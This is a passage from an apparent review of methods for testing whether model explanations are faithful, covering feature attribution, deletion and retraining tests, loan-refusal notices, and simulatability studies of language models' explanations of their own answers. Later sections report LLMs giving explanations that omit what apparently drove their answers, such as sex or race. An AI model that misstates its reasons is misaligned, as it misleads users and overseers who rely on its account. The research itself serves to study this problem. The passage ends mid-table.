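They repeated the experiment with lightness, using 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Networks trained on data in which darker pictures tended to show animals and lighter ones vehicles reached an AUC of 0.97, but this fell to 0.64 once lightness no longer indicated the class. Networks trained with lightness changes unrelated to the class stayed at 0.89. Yet for four of the five attribution methods, the importance assigned to lightness depended mainly on how light the test image was, regardless of the network.

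Watermarks received less importance in networks trained with uninformative watermarks than in networks trained without any. If suppression had caused the watermarks to be highlighted, their importance should have been higher in the networks trained with them, so these experiments are not evidence that suppression was the cause.

### Whether importance requires an association with the outcome

To prevent such misreadings, Wilming, Budding and colleagues proposed that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property. They argue that people rely on it whenever they use explanations to check a model, make discoveries or choose what to change. A doctor who sees "breakfast" near the top of an explanation may wrongly conclude that breakfast affects the risk of diabetes,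 or that the model is broken.

The rule is necessary but not sufficient, so a false explanation can satisfy it. In the lender's town, income is associated with default, so "low income" passes although the model ignores income. Pattern would also credit income. If a refusal, a listed postcode and a low income are each coded as 1, the covariance with the lender's decision is 0.25 for postcode and 0.225 for income. Pattern relies on correlations with the output, which is why it removes suppressors but also credits proxies that the model never uses.

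Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest getting round this by keeping only the features that both their rule and a conventional attribution method select. In the loan case, that would correctly leave only postcode if the conventional method assigns income a score of zero, as marginal Shapley values do.

But the rule also excludes features that matter only in combination. Neither of the two coins discussed earlier is associated with the outcome on its own, so both would be unimportant under the rule. The three features in the PatternLocal example are not individually associated with the outcome either, although Gjølbye and colleagues count it as a success that their method identifies x₁ and x₂ as important. In the XAI-TRIS task with paired signs, every pixel has the same distribution in both classes. The shapes still count as important in the benchmark, because its version of the rule also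 includes features that are related to the class by construction.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that effects can cancel out and hide a real relationship, but consider this largely irrelevant in practice. That may be reasonable for many tabular datasets, where features that interact usually also have some association with the outcome on their own, but it is harder to accept for images, where a single pixel often means little without its neighbours. Their paper also lists this kind of case as future work.

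### What it means to use a feature

One objection to the rule is that the model does use the suppressor, so leaving breakfast out of the explanation would hide something a hospital needs to know. If nurses stopped recording breakfast, or patients lied about it, the diagnoses would get worse. Clark and colleagues accept that a change in a suppressor's distribution can harm a model as much as a change in an informative feature's distribution. Haufe and colleagues note that a developer who wants to remove unused features needs a list of everything the model uses.

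They reply that it is unclear what "using" a feature means. In the second small example, the output is independent of X₂, and changing X₂ in the world wouldn't affect the output, because X₁ would change by the same amount in the opposite direction. It seems odd to say that a model bases its decisions on a feature that doesn't affect them.

The diabetes model shows what the two sides mean. Its estimate depends on G − 0.4C. If a patient eats and records 10 more units of carbohydrate, G rises by 4 and the estimate stays the same. If the patient records 10 more units without eating them, the estimate falls. The model responds to the entry on the form, but not to the breakfast. A faithful explanation should report the response to the entry, since it concerns what the model does with its inputs, but "breakfast is important" is a poor way to say it. "The model uses breakfast to adjust the glucose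 reading" would be accurate and much harder to misread.

The same ambiguity affects rules against discrimination. Wilming, Budding and colleagues imagine a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A model that subtracts the normal level for each sex can diagnose both groups equally well and give both the same distribution of scores. It would satisfy a rule that requires equal rates of diagnosis but break a rule against changing a decision when only the recorded sex changes. A model without sex as an input would satisfy the second rule, but it would produce more false alarms for the sex with the higher normal level.

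It is clearer to report the two properties separately than to combine them in one score. According to Clark and colleagues, a model that uses all the features together with a statistical test of each feature alone can separate four kinds of feature. In the examples used here, they are:

| | Associated with the outcome | Not associated with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the entry changes the output | Postcode, for the lender | Breakfast, for the diabetes model |
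| Changing the entry leaves the output the same | Income, for the lender | Application number, for the lender |

Data alone can't always show whether a feature is a suppressor or a cause of the outcome. Suppose Y and X₂ are independent fair coin tosses and X₁ records whether they differ. X₂ is then a suppressor, because it has no effect on Y but helps a model recover Y from X₁. The data would have the same distribution if X₁ and X₂ were the independent tosses and Y recorded whether they differed, but X₂ would then be a cause of Y.

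Martin and Haufe therefore argue that measuring a feature's importance in combination with others requires causal knowledge. Their version of Shapley values sets the other features to chosen values instead of observing them. Once someone sets the glucose reading, it no longer carries any information about diabetes, so knowing the breakfast doesn't help and breakfast gets zero. The method requires a causal graph, which it may not be possible to infer from the data. The resulting values also describe how features relate to diabetes itself, so a zero for breakfast doesn't mean that the hospital's model ignores it.

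## Tests that delete or replace the features an explanation names

Many tests of faithfulness assume that deleting a feature the model relies on should change its output. These tests rightly pass an explanation that names a suppressor variable, because the model relies on it. When an explanation names a proxy, the result can depend on what the tester replaces the deleted feature with.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

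*ERASER* defines two measures for rationales. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives its predicted class for input x, and let r be the features the explanation names.

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when it receives only the named features, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those features are removed, so higher is better. An attribution gives every word a score, so *ERASER* treats the highest-scoring words as the named features and averages the results over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

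Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced a measure that uses the numbers themselves:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the attribution and I is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the tester chooses. The product I · φ is the sum of each feature's change times its attribution, and it predicts how far the output will fall. The measure is the squared difference between this prediction and the actual fall, averaged over many changes, so a perfect attribution scores 0.

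### The lender's answer under these measures

A loan form needs a postcode and an income, so a tester has to replace these values rather than delete them. In one example, an applicant with a low income and a listed postcode is refused, and the explanation names income. A refusal counts as 1.

To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps the income and replaces the postcode. If the lender accepts the new postcode, the model accepts the applicant, and sufficiency is 1 − 0 = 1, the worst possible score. If the tester instead draws the new postcode from applicants with the same income, 95% of whom live in listed postcodes, the average output is 0.95 and sufficiency is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, nearly a pass.

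To measure comprehensiveness, the tester keeps the postcode and replaces the income. The model still refuses whatever the new income is, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. This correctly shows that the refusal didn't depend on income.

| Source of the replacement value | Income: sufficiency | Income: comprehensiveness | Postcode: sufficiency | Postcode: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
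| A random applicant | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A random applicant with the same value of the kept feature | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The correlation affects the test only when the tester uses the kept income to choose the new postcode. Conditional Shapley values fill in missing features the same way. Nineteen times out of twenty, the new postcode is of the kind the test was supposed to remove, and the model refuses the applicant because of it. Choosing the postcode this way also makes the true explanation look bad, by lowering the comprehensiveness of postcode from 1 to 0.05. If the two features always matched, the false and true explanations would get identical scores.

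A comprehensiveness of 0 doesn't always mean that the model ignores a feature. If a lender's model refused everyone who had either a low income or a listed postcode, an applicant who had both would still be refused after just one was replaced. Each feature would score 0, although the model used both. Replacing them together would show that at least one matters.

Infidelity also depends on how the tester changes the features. If a listed postcode and a low income are coded as 1 and the alternatives as 0, with postcode first, the lender's answer is the attribution [0, 1]. When the tester changes one feature at a time, this attribution predicts no effect from changing the postcode and a full reversal from changing the income. Both predictions are wrong by 1, so infidelity is 1. But if the tester replaces the whole form with that of a random applicant, which the definition also allows, the attribution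 is wrong for only 50 of the 1,000 applicants, and infidelity is 0.05. If the tester always uses the same replacement form, any attribution with the right total scores 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods that guarantee the right total pass such a test trivially.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines sufficiency as the share of cases fitting the explanation that get the same prediction, so a high score is good. Measuring it doesn't involve replacing any features. The explanation "low income" scores 0.95, but it would score 0.5 for the same model in a town where income and postcode were unrelated.

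Dasgupta and colleagues accept this dependence on the population. They suggest that an explanation of an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. They also split a set of census records into two populations and compared explanation methods on a related measure, which checks whether cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. A different method scored best in each population. Dependence on the population makes sense for a summary of a model's predictions, but whether a model uses income shouldn't depend on who has applied recently.

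### Unfamiliar inputs and restored information

A tester who ignores the income when choosing a new postcode avoids restoring the deleted information, but may create a form unlike any real one, which is also a weakness of marginal Shapley values. If the two features always agree, every realistic form with the original income also has the original kind of postcode, so the replacement must either make the form unrealistic or restore the deleted information.

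Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to testing explanations on unrealistic inputs. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, they argue, but the model's response to an unfamiliar input depends partly on its random starting weights. They find the more common objection, that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange, too weak. For one fixed model, they argue, replacing the features clearly caused the change.

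One example is a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To test an explanation, an evaluator replaces the word with a mask token, a placeholder for missing text. Every score then depends on the model's output for an input that contains only the placeholder, which never appeared in training. The training data did not determine that output, so that output can't be evidence of what the model learned.

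Hase and colleagues compared five ways to remove words, using ten copies each of two language models on two datasets. They removed words at random and took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered inputs were less unfamiliar to the model. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and with attention masking, which stops the model from using a word in its calculations. Filling the gaps with likely words from another language model often left accuracy more than 10 percentage points below that of the best method. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of familiarity, because it would also stay high if a replacement restored the deleted information.

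Their remedy is to add copies of the training examples with most of the words removed, so that such inputs are no longer new to the model. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and almost eliminated the differences between methods of removal. It also changed how explanations scored. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Anchors, which looks for rules that preserve a prediction, had a better sufficiency score than LIME for ordinary models (11.9 points against 20.0, where lower is better). For models trained with the added copies, LIME scored better (27.1 against 31.0). Comprehensiveness scores were mostly lower for these models, by up to 24 points for explanations found by random search. Many of the good scores for ordinary models may therefore have come from how those models respond to unfamiliar inputs.

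The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires an attribution to predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance. The changes must also be valid, which for masking means that the model's training included masked text.

When features are correlated, training on incomplete inputs can help a wrong explanation do well on the sufficiency test. Suppose the lender's training data included some forms without a postcode, each labelled with the correct decision. The model would learn to use income on those forms. "Low income" would then nearly pass the sufficiency test, even if the model still decided every complete form by postcode alone.

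In medical imaging, an unfamiliar replacement can hide nearly all the differences between explanations. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested heat maps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They deleted patches of each scan, starting with those the heat map ranked most important, and measured the area under the curve of the network's confidence. A lower area means that confidence fell faster. When they replaced the deleted patches with ones far darker than anything in the scans, the best method scored 0.346 and random deletion scored 0.355. With attention masking, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. HiResCAM did no better than random deletion with dark patches but clearly beat it with attention masking. The top-ranked method also changed, but the margins were too small to mean much.

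Other researchers make the replacements more realistic. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) presents ROAD, which estimates each deleted pixel from its neighbours and adds some noise. The missing pixels are then harder to detect, so the shape of the deleted area reveals less about what the image shows. But the estimates rely on the correlation between neighbouring pixels. On a loan form, the same approach would estimate the postcode from the income and restore most of the information the tester had deleted.

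### Removing features and retraining

Another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to train a new model on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this test as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a chosen share of the highest-ranked pixels with a fixed value.
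3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts in favour of the explanation method.

Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image from ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered images reached 63.5%. So most of the fall occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the original network, not because information was lost. In the full test, several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking.

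The 63.5% also shows how much information the remaining pixels share with the deleted ones. A retrained model can use that information even if the original model didn't. In the lender's town, removing income and retraining on repayment records would slightly raise the model's squared error, but removing the postcode would not. ROAR would therefore rank "low income" above "postcode", although the original model used only the postcode.

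Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different model and that its accuracy may not fall until every copy of the same information is removed. They advise testers to blank out any inputs the original model is known to ignore, then retrain. That would solve the problem in the loan case, but a tester who already knew that the model ignored income wouldn't need the test.

*Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) reports the same effect in simulated data with many correlated features. The model's score was 0.7899 in each of the first three rounds, although each round removed the feature ranked most important.

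Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) give an example from film reviews in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. If a review calls a film "great" and adds that the writer "really liked it", a model retrained without the word "great" can still recognise the review as positive. They therefore remove a few words, retrain, compute the importance of the remaining words for the new model, and repeat. "Liked" should then become important and be removed next. On a set of long medical records about diabetes, only this recursive version showed that gradients were better than random guesses at identifying important words.

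The recursive test still can't show which of two identical features the original model used. Accuracy stays the same until both are removed, whichever one the tester removes first. Madsen and colleagues' check used four features that carried the same information, and they counted any order of removal as correct. That is reasonable for judging whether a method finds informative features, but a refused loan applicant needs to know which feature the lender used.

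In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue that ROAR underrates explanation methods because it relies on the false assumption that a model uses all the relevant information in the data. They propose keeping the highest-ranked features instead of removing them. On its own, this change doesn't help detect a proxy, since a new model given only the incomes could reproduce 95% of the lender's decisions.

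Their fastest variant is more promising because it retrains only the network's last layer. If the earlier layers discard income, the last layer can't learn to use it, and an explanation that names income will fail the test. But the earlier layers may pass on information about income that the original last layer ignored, and the retrained one could start using it.

An explanation can also score better on ROAR by containing less information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) with two independent coin tosses, where the outcome equals the first. One attribution names either the first or the second toss, depending on the model. Another always names the first toss, so it reveals nothing about the model, but it scores better because removing that toss always destroys the information about the outcome.

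Song and colleagues then blurred real heat maps. Blurring can't add information about the network, but blurring with a Gaussian filter improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. This is probably because the tests remove whole areas when they follow a blurred map, but remove scattered pixels and leave their neighbours in place when they follow a sharper one. On pictures of birds, removing half the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, but removing a random rectangle of the same size left it with 28%. Yeh and colleagues had already suggested removing squares for this reason.

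### How the measures reverse each other's rankings

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe measures of faithfulness in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to run the model on (the comparisons), how to decide how far each response counts in favour of the explanation (the assessment), and how to combine the assessments into one score, usually by averaging (the aggregation). They express eight existing measures this way, but leave out ROAR because it changes the model as well as the inputs.

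In these terms, the lender's two sufficiency scores, 1 and 0.05, differ only in their comparisons. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ in both comparisons and assessment. Sufficiency keeps the named features, and a steady output counts in the explanation's favor, while comprehensiveness removes them, and a fall in output counts in its favor.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank the same explanations differently. In their example, a model with four features scores 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features of each as its rationale.

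| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one measure. The first attribution exactly matches the effect of removing each feature, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, so it has the worst sufficiency.

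The proof shows that such reversals are possible but doesn't show that they are common. *ERASER* contains a small reversal on film reviews, where gradients did better than attention weights on comprehensiveness (0.142 against 0.129) but worse on sufficiency (0.112 against 0.097).

### Loan-refusal notices

Shanklin and colleagues argue that what an explanation is used for can narrow the choice of measure, citing the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Each notice must give the principal reasons for the refusal. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this requirement, the reasons must describe the "factors actually considered or scored". A lender that decided by postcode would break this rule by citing low income, even if income predicted its refusals well.

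The notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the grounds for their decisions, and they can't do this if lenders can cite a harmless feature instead of the real grounds. In 2025 the consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on applying the rule to complex algorithms, but the law and the official interpretation still apply.

The case study examines a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their predicted log odds of default among the factors, and the notice names those with the largest shares. When the calculation leaves out a factor, it uses the reference profile's values for that factor, regardless of the applicant's other features. In the constructed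 loan case, the procedure would therefore attribute the whole difference to postcode and none of it to income.

Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to choose a reference profile that only just qualifies for a loan. A notice explaining a refusal should show where the application fell short of approval. One of the regulation's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure allows such a profile, although the bank's researchers used a much stronger one in their example.

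The setting gives less guidance on features that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log odds of default, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting feature would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either feature the notice names. If the record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

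Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't work when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing just one of them has no effect, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice between these rankings open.

### Whether disagreement makes the measures unreliable

Other researchers draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miquel Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who judged some fidelity measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues also cite researchers who question whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for graph neural networks at all.

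An explanation can be accurate or inaccurate only if it makes a definite claim. A rationale might claim that the prediction depends on the named features, or that those features are enough to produce it. Tests of different claims can disagree even when both tests are sound, and which claim matters depends on how the explanation will be used.

This works well for the lender. The score of 0.05 is correct if "low income" means that a low income usually predicts a refusal, while the score of 1 is correct if it means that the model refuses anyone with a low income, whatever their postcode. A rule about the factors a lender actually considered concerns how the model uses income, so the tester should change income and postcode separately.

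But the pessimists have a point when a score reflects something nobody meant to measure, such as the random start of training, the darkness of a patch or the blurriness of a heat map, because context can't justify such a score. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish disagreements about what to measure from errors in measuring it, and accept that the choice of replacement values can involve either. When features are correlated, that choice can determine whether a false explanation passes. A lender that chose the replacement values after seeing the results could report a sufficiency of 0.05 for a reason its model never used, so a regulator that relied on these tests would need to set the values in advance.

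## Testing language models' explanations of their own answers

A language model usually explains its own answer in a few sentences. Deletion tests are hard to apply to these explanations because the sentences don't give each feature a score. Many researchers instead test how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers, which they call simulatability.

### The gain from an explanation

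An observer may predict well without any explanation, so Mayne and colleagues measure how much the explanation adds. Their test has four steps:

1. A language model reads a record, such as a description of a patient, chooses between two answers and explains its choice.
2. The researchers pick a second record that resembles the first.
3. Another language model, the predictor, reads both records and the first answer, then guesses the model's answer for the second record. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
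4. The model answers for the second record, and the researchers check both guesses.

If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, then

normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations produce. It is 1 if they make every guess correct, 0 if they make no difference and negative if they make the guesses worse.

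The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available in January 2026. Of the 7,000 pairs it used, 6,000 came from existing datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and staff turnover. The records in each of these pairs differed in at most two features. The other 1,000 pairs were invented dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. Five language models served as predictors.

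Explanations helped for every model. The gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, where the predictors' average accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. It also varied by subject, from 6.0% on the driving dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. A gain of 100% was impossible because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues estimated the maximum possible gain for two models, at 77.8% and 91.0%. The actual gain for both was about 35%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

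### Misleading explanations

The researchers called an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guessed wrong when given it. The rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. The predictors may have gotten some of those guesses wrong without the explanation too, so the rates don't show how often an explanation caused the errors.

In one dilemma, a car could drive on into a barrier and kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving. When the men and women changed places and everything else stayed the same, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could explain a single reversal.

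Other pairs are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a black, divorced woman whose record was otherwise identical. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it probably left out something that mattered, but we can't tell from this pair which one.

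### Explanations by other models

An explanation might help just by giving the predictor useful background. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. They did this for the top three models in each of five families.

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Difference in points |
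|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, by more than chance would explain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to those workings. The explanations behind that part of the gain may still be true, since two models can rely on the same features, but they aren't evidence that a model can report its own reasons. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models random preferences, which an outside model couldn't have guessed.

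One example shows both the advantage and the drawback of changing two features at once. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's cited her low salary and junior post, given her age and education. In the second record, she had a higher degree and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's second answer correctly when given that model's own explanation and wrongly when given the other model's. But GPT-5.2 might have changed its answer because of the degree, in which case its explanation helped the predictors while naming the wrong feature.

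Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, also found that much of the benefit carries over between models. They asked three language models questions about short passages and had GPT-5 mini predict each model's answer to a second question on the same passage. Seeing Llama 3 8B's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the other models. In one case, the predictor had guessed a founding date for an "Office of Eastern Medicine". After seeing in the reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. This information about the passage would help to predict any competent reader's answer.

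In the same study, explanations that models wrote after answering added only 2.8 to 4.5 points, far less than step-by-step reasoning. But Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' short explanations helped more than their much longer reasoning. The difference may come from the tasks. Notes on a passage are useful because a second question about it often concerns a different fact, whereas a second patient requires the same judgement as the first.

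### Whether naming a correlated feature can earn a gain

The formula doesn't require an explanation to name a feature that the model uses. Mayne and colleagues don't test explanations that name a correlated feature instead, but the loan case shows what the definition implies.

Suppose the lender's model refuses applicants based on their postcode but cites low income. An observer reads one refused applicant's form and then predicts the decisions on other applicants. Without the stated reason, the observer guesses from job, savings and other entries that tend to correlate with postcode, and is right 80% of the time. Given the stated reason, the observer predicts from income and is right 95% of the time. The gain is (0.95 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.75.

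Suppose a tester assigns postcodes to the forms at random, giving half the forms a listed postcode, so that postcode has no connection with income or anything else. Any prediction that ignores the postcode is then right half the time, so the false explanation doesn't improve predictions.

| Explanation | Real applicants | Postcodes assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% correct | 50% correct |
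| "Low income" | 95% correct, gain 0.75 | 50% correct, gain 0 |
| "Listed postcode" | 100% correct, gain 1 | 100% correct, gain 1 |

The model and the explanation are the same in both columns. A high gain on real records, like high fidelity, shows that an explanation helps predict the model's answers on similar records, but it doesn't show that the model used the feature named in the explanation.

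Three details in the paper's appendices affect how far this applies to the reported gains. First, the researchers removed duplicate records, which weakens correlations. If the lender's form asked only for income and postcode, the 1,000 applicants would shrink to four records, one for each combination, and the correlation would vanish. Longer forms preserve more of it. If the other entries had 100 equally common combinations, unrelated to income or postcode, about 99 distinct records would remain in each of the two large groups of applicants and about 22 in each of the two small ones. Income and postcode would still agree in 82% of the records.

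The researchers also balanced each set of similar records to include a mix of true outcomes. This keeps the predictor from succeeding by always giving the same answer, but it doesn't make the features independent.

The most relevant check varied how many features could differ between the records. For Qwen 3 32B, the gain was highest when the records differed in just one feature, and it fell as the limit rose to three and then five. Two correlated features can't change together in a pair that differs in only one, so "low income" gives the wrong prediction whenever income or postcode changes. The higher gain on these pairs is some evidence that the gains don't come mainly from features that change together, though the result covers only one of the 18 models.

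Even on those pairs, a false explanation could also produce a gain by correcting predictors who wrongly expect the model's answer to change. When the answer stayed the same, predictors without an explanation made this mistake in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. With an explanation, they made it in 12% to 20%. Any explanation that directs attention to an unchanged feature can correct the mistake, whether or not the model uses that feature.

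The effect could be large. Suppose a loan form has ten entries, the model uses only the postcode, and the two forms in each pair differ in one entry chosen at random. An observer who has no explanation and expects a different decision a third of the time is right in 63% of cases. An observer who believes the explanation "low income" is wrong only when the income or the postcode changes, so is right in 80% of cases. That is a gain of about 0.45, measured as a fraction of the possible improvement. Naming any other entry that the model ignores would give the same gain.

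Mayne and colleagues have published their pairs, so other researchers could look for both effects by calculating the gain separately for pairs where the named feature changed, pairs where only a correlated feature changed, and pairs where neither changed.

### Predictors that bypass the explanation

A predictor may also do well by solving the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues had four language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. The explanations were lists of concepts, scores for individual words, or reasons written by a small language model, and none came from the classifiers themselves.

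The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 0.5. On several datasets, predictors that had only a task description and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour, scored above 0.7. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts misled both.

Explanations improved on this only slightly for three of the four predictors, and the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the opposite pattern. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. For a classifier that chose between dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against it, yet both had an average score of 0.712. Explicitly telling the predictors to imitate the classifier generally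 lowered their scores. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a predictor can't rely on knowing the right answer.

Poché and colleagues suspect that the predictors mostly solve the task themselves and that explanations have little effect on their predictions, but they acknowledge that their results don't prove the explanations go unused. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently.

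The normalized gain partly guards against this because it subtracts the predictor's performance without explanations, but its size still depends on the predictor. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations added about 5 percentage points for the two strongest predictors and 11 to 12 for the other three.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Hiding the names of the classes is one way to stop a predictor from solving the task. An earlier test replaced "surgeon" and "dentist" with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1", so predictors had to learn what each label meant from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues show that this creates a different shortcut. They added a deliberately empty explanation that gives the name of the predicted class as the reason for the prediction. It only links "Class_0" to "surgeon", yet it beat every real explanation method. They recommend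 including such a baseline in any test with hidden labels and choosing more texts that the classifier gets wrong.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) dealt with an earlier form of this problem in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. In their test, the observer predicts the same answer that the explanation is about, so an explanation can succeed by repeating that answer. Asked what runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, one model answered "exhaustion" and explained that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Human explanations often leak the answer too. The researchers estimated that they did so about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

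Their measure first sorts explanations by whether an observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. Within each group, it takes the average improvement in accuracy over an observer who sees only the question. The final score gives the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS₁ is the improvement in accuracy for explanations that leak the answer, and LAS₀ is the improvement for those that don't. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The plain average is a rise of 26 points, but the adjusted score is 10 because it weights the two groups equally.

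This adjustment doesn't identify which explanations name a proxy. "The applicant has a low income" doesn't repeat the lender's decision, but it predicts a refusal correctly 95% of the time, so the measure would usually count it as a leak. Leaking explanations therefore include some that restate the answer and some that name a good predictor of it, whether or not the model used that predictor.

Leakage matters less for Mayne and colleagues' normalized gain, because their predictors already have the first answer and must predict a different one.

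### Changing one concept at a time

A more direct test changes a single concept in the question, such as a person's sex, and checks whether the answer changes. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. After the researchers swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited skills and age but never sex.

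Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure called causal concept faithfulness, which uses two numbers for each concept in a question:

- The causal effect is how far the model's distribution of answers shifts when someone changes the concept and keeps the rest of the question the same. The measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
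- The explanation-implied effect is how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence on the answer.

The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between these two sets of numbers. If the lender's form contained postcode, income and savings, only postcode would have an effect, but the explanations would cite only income, so the score would be −0.5. Explanations that always cited only postcode would score 1. The correlation between income and postcode among real applicants doesn't affect either score, because the test changes each entry separately.

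The researchers applied the measure to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. They had GPT-4o identify the concepts and rewrite the questions, and they collected 50 answers to each version.

| Model | Social bias questions (90% interval) | Medical questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
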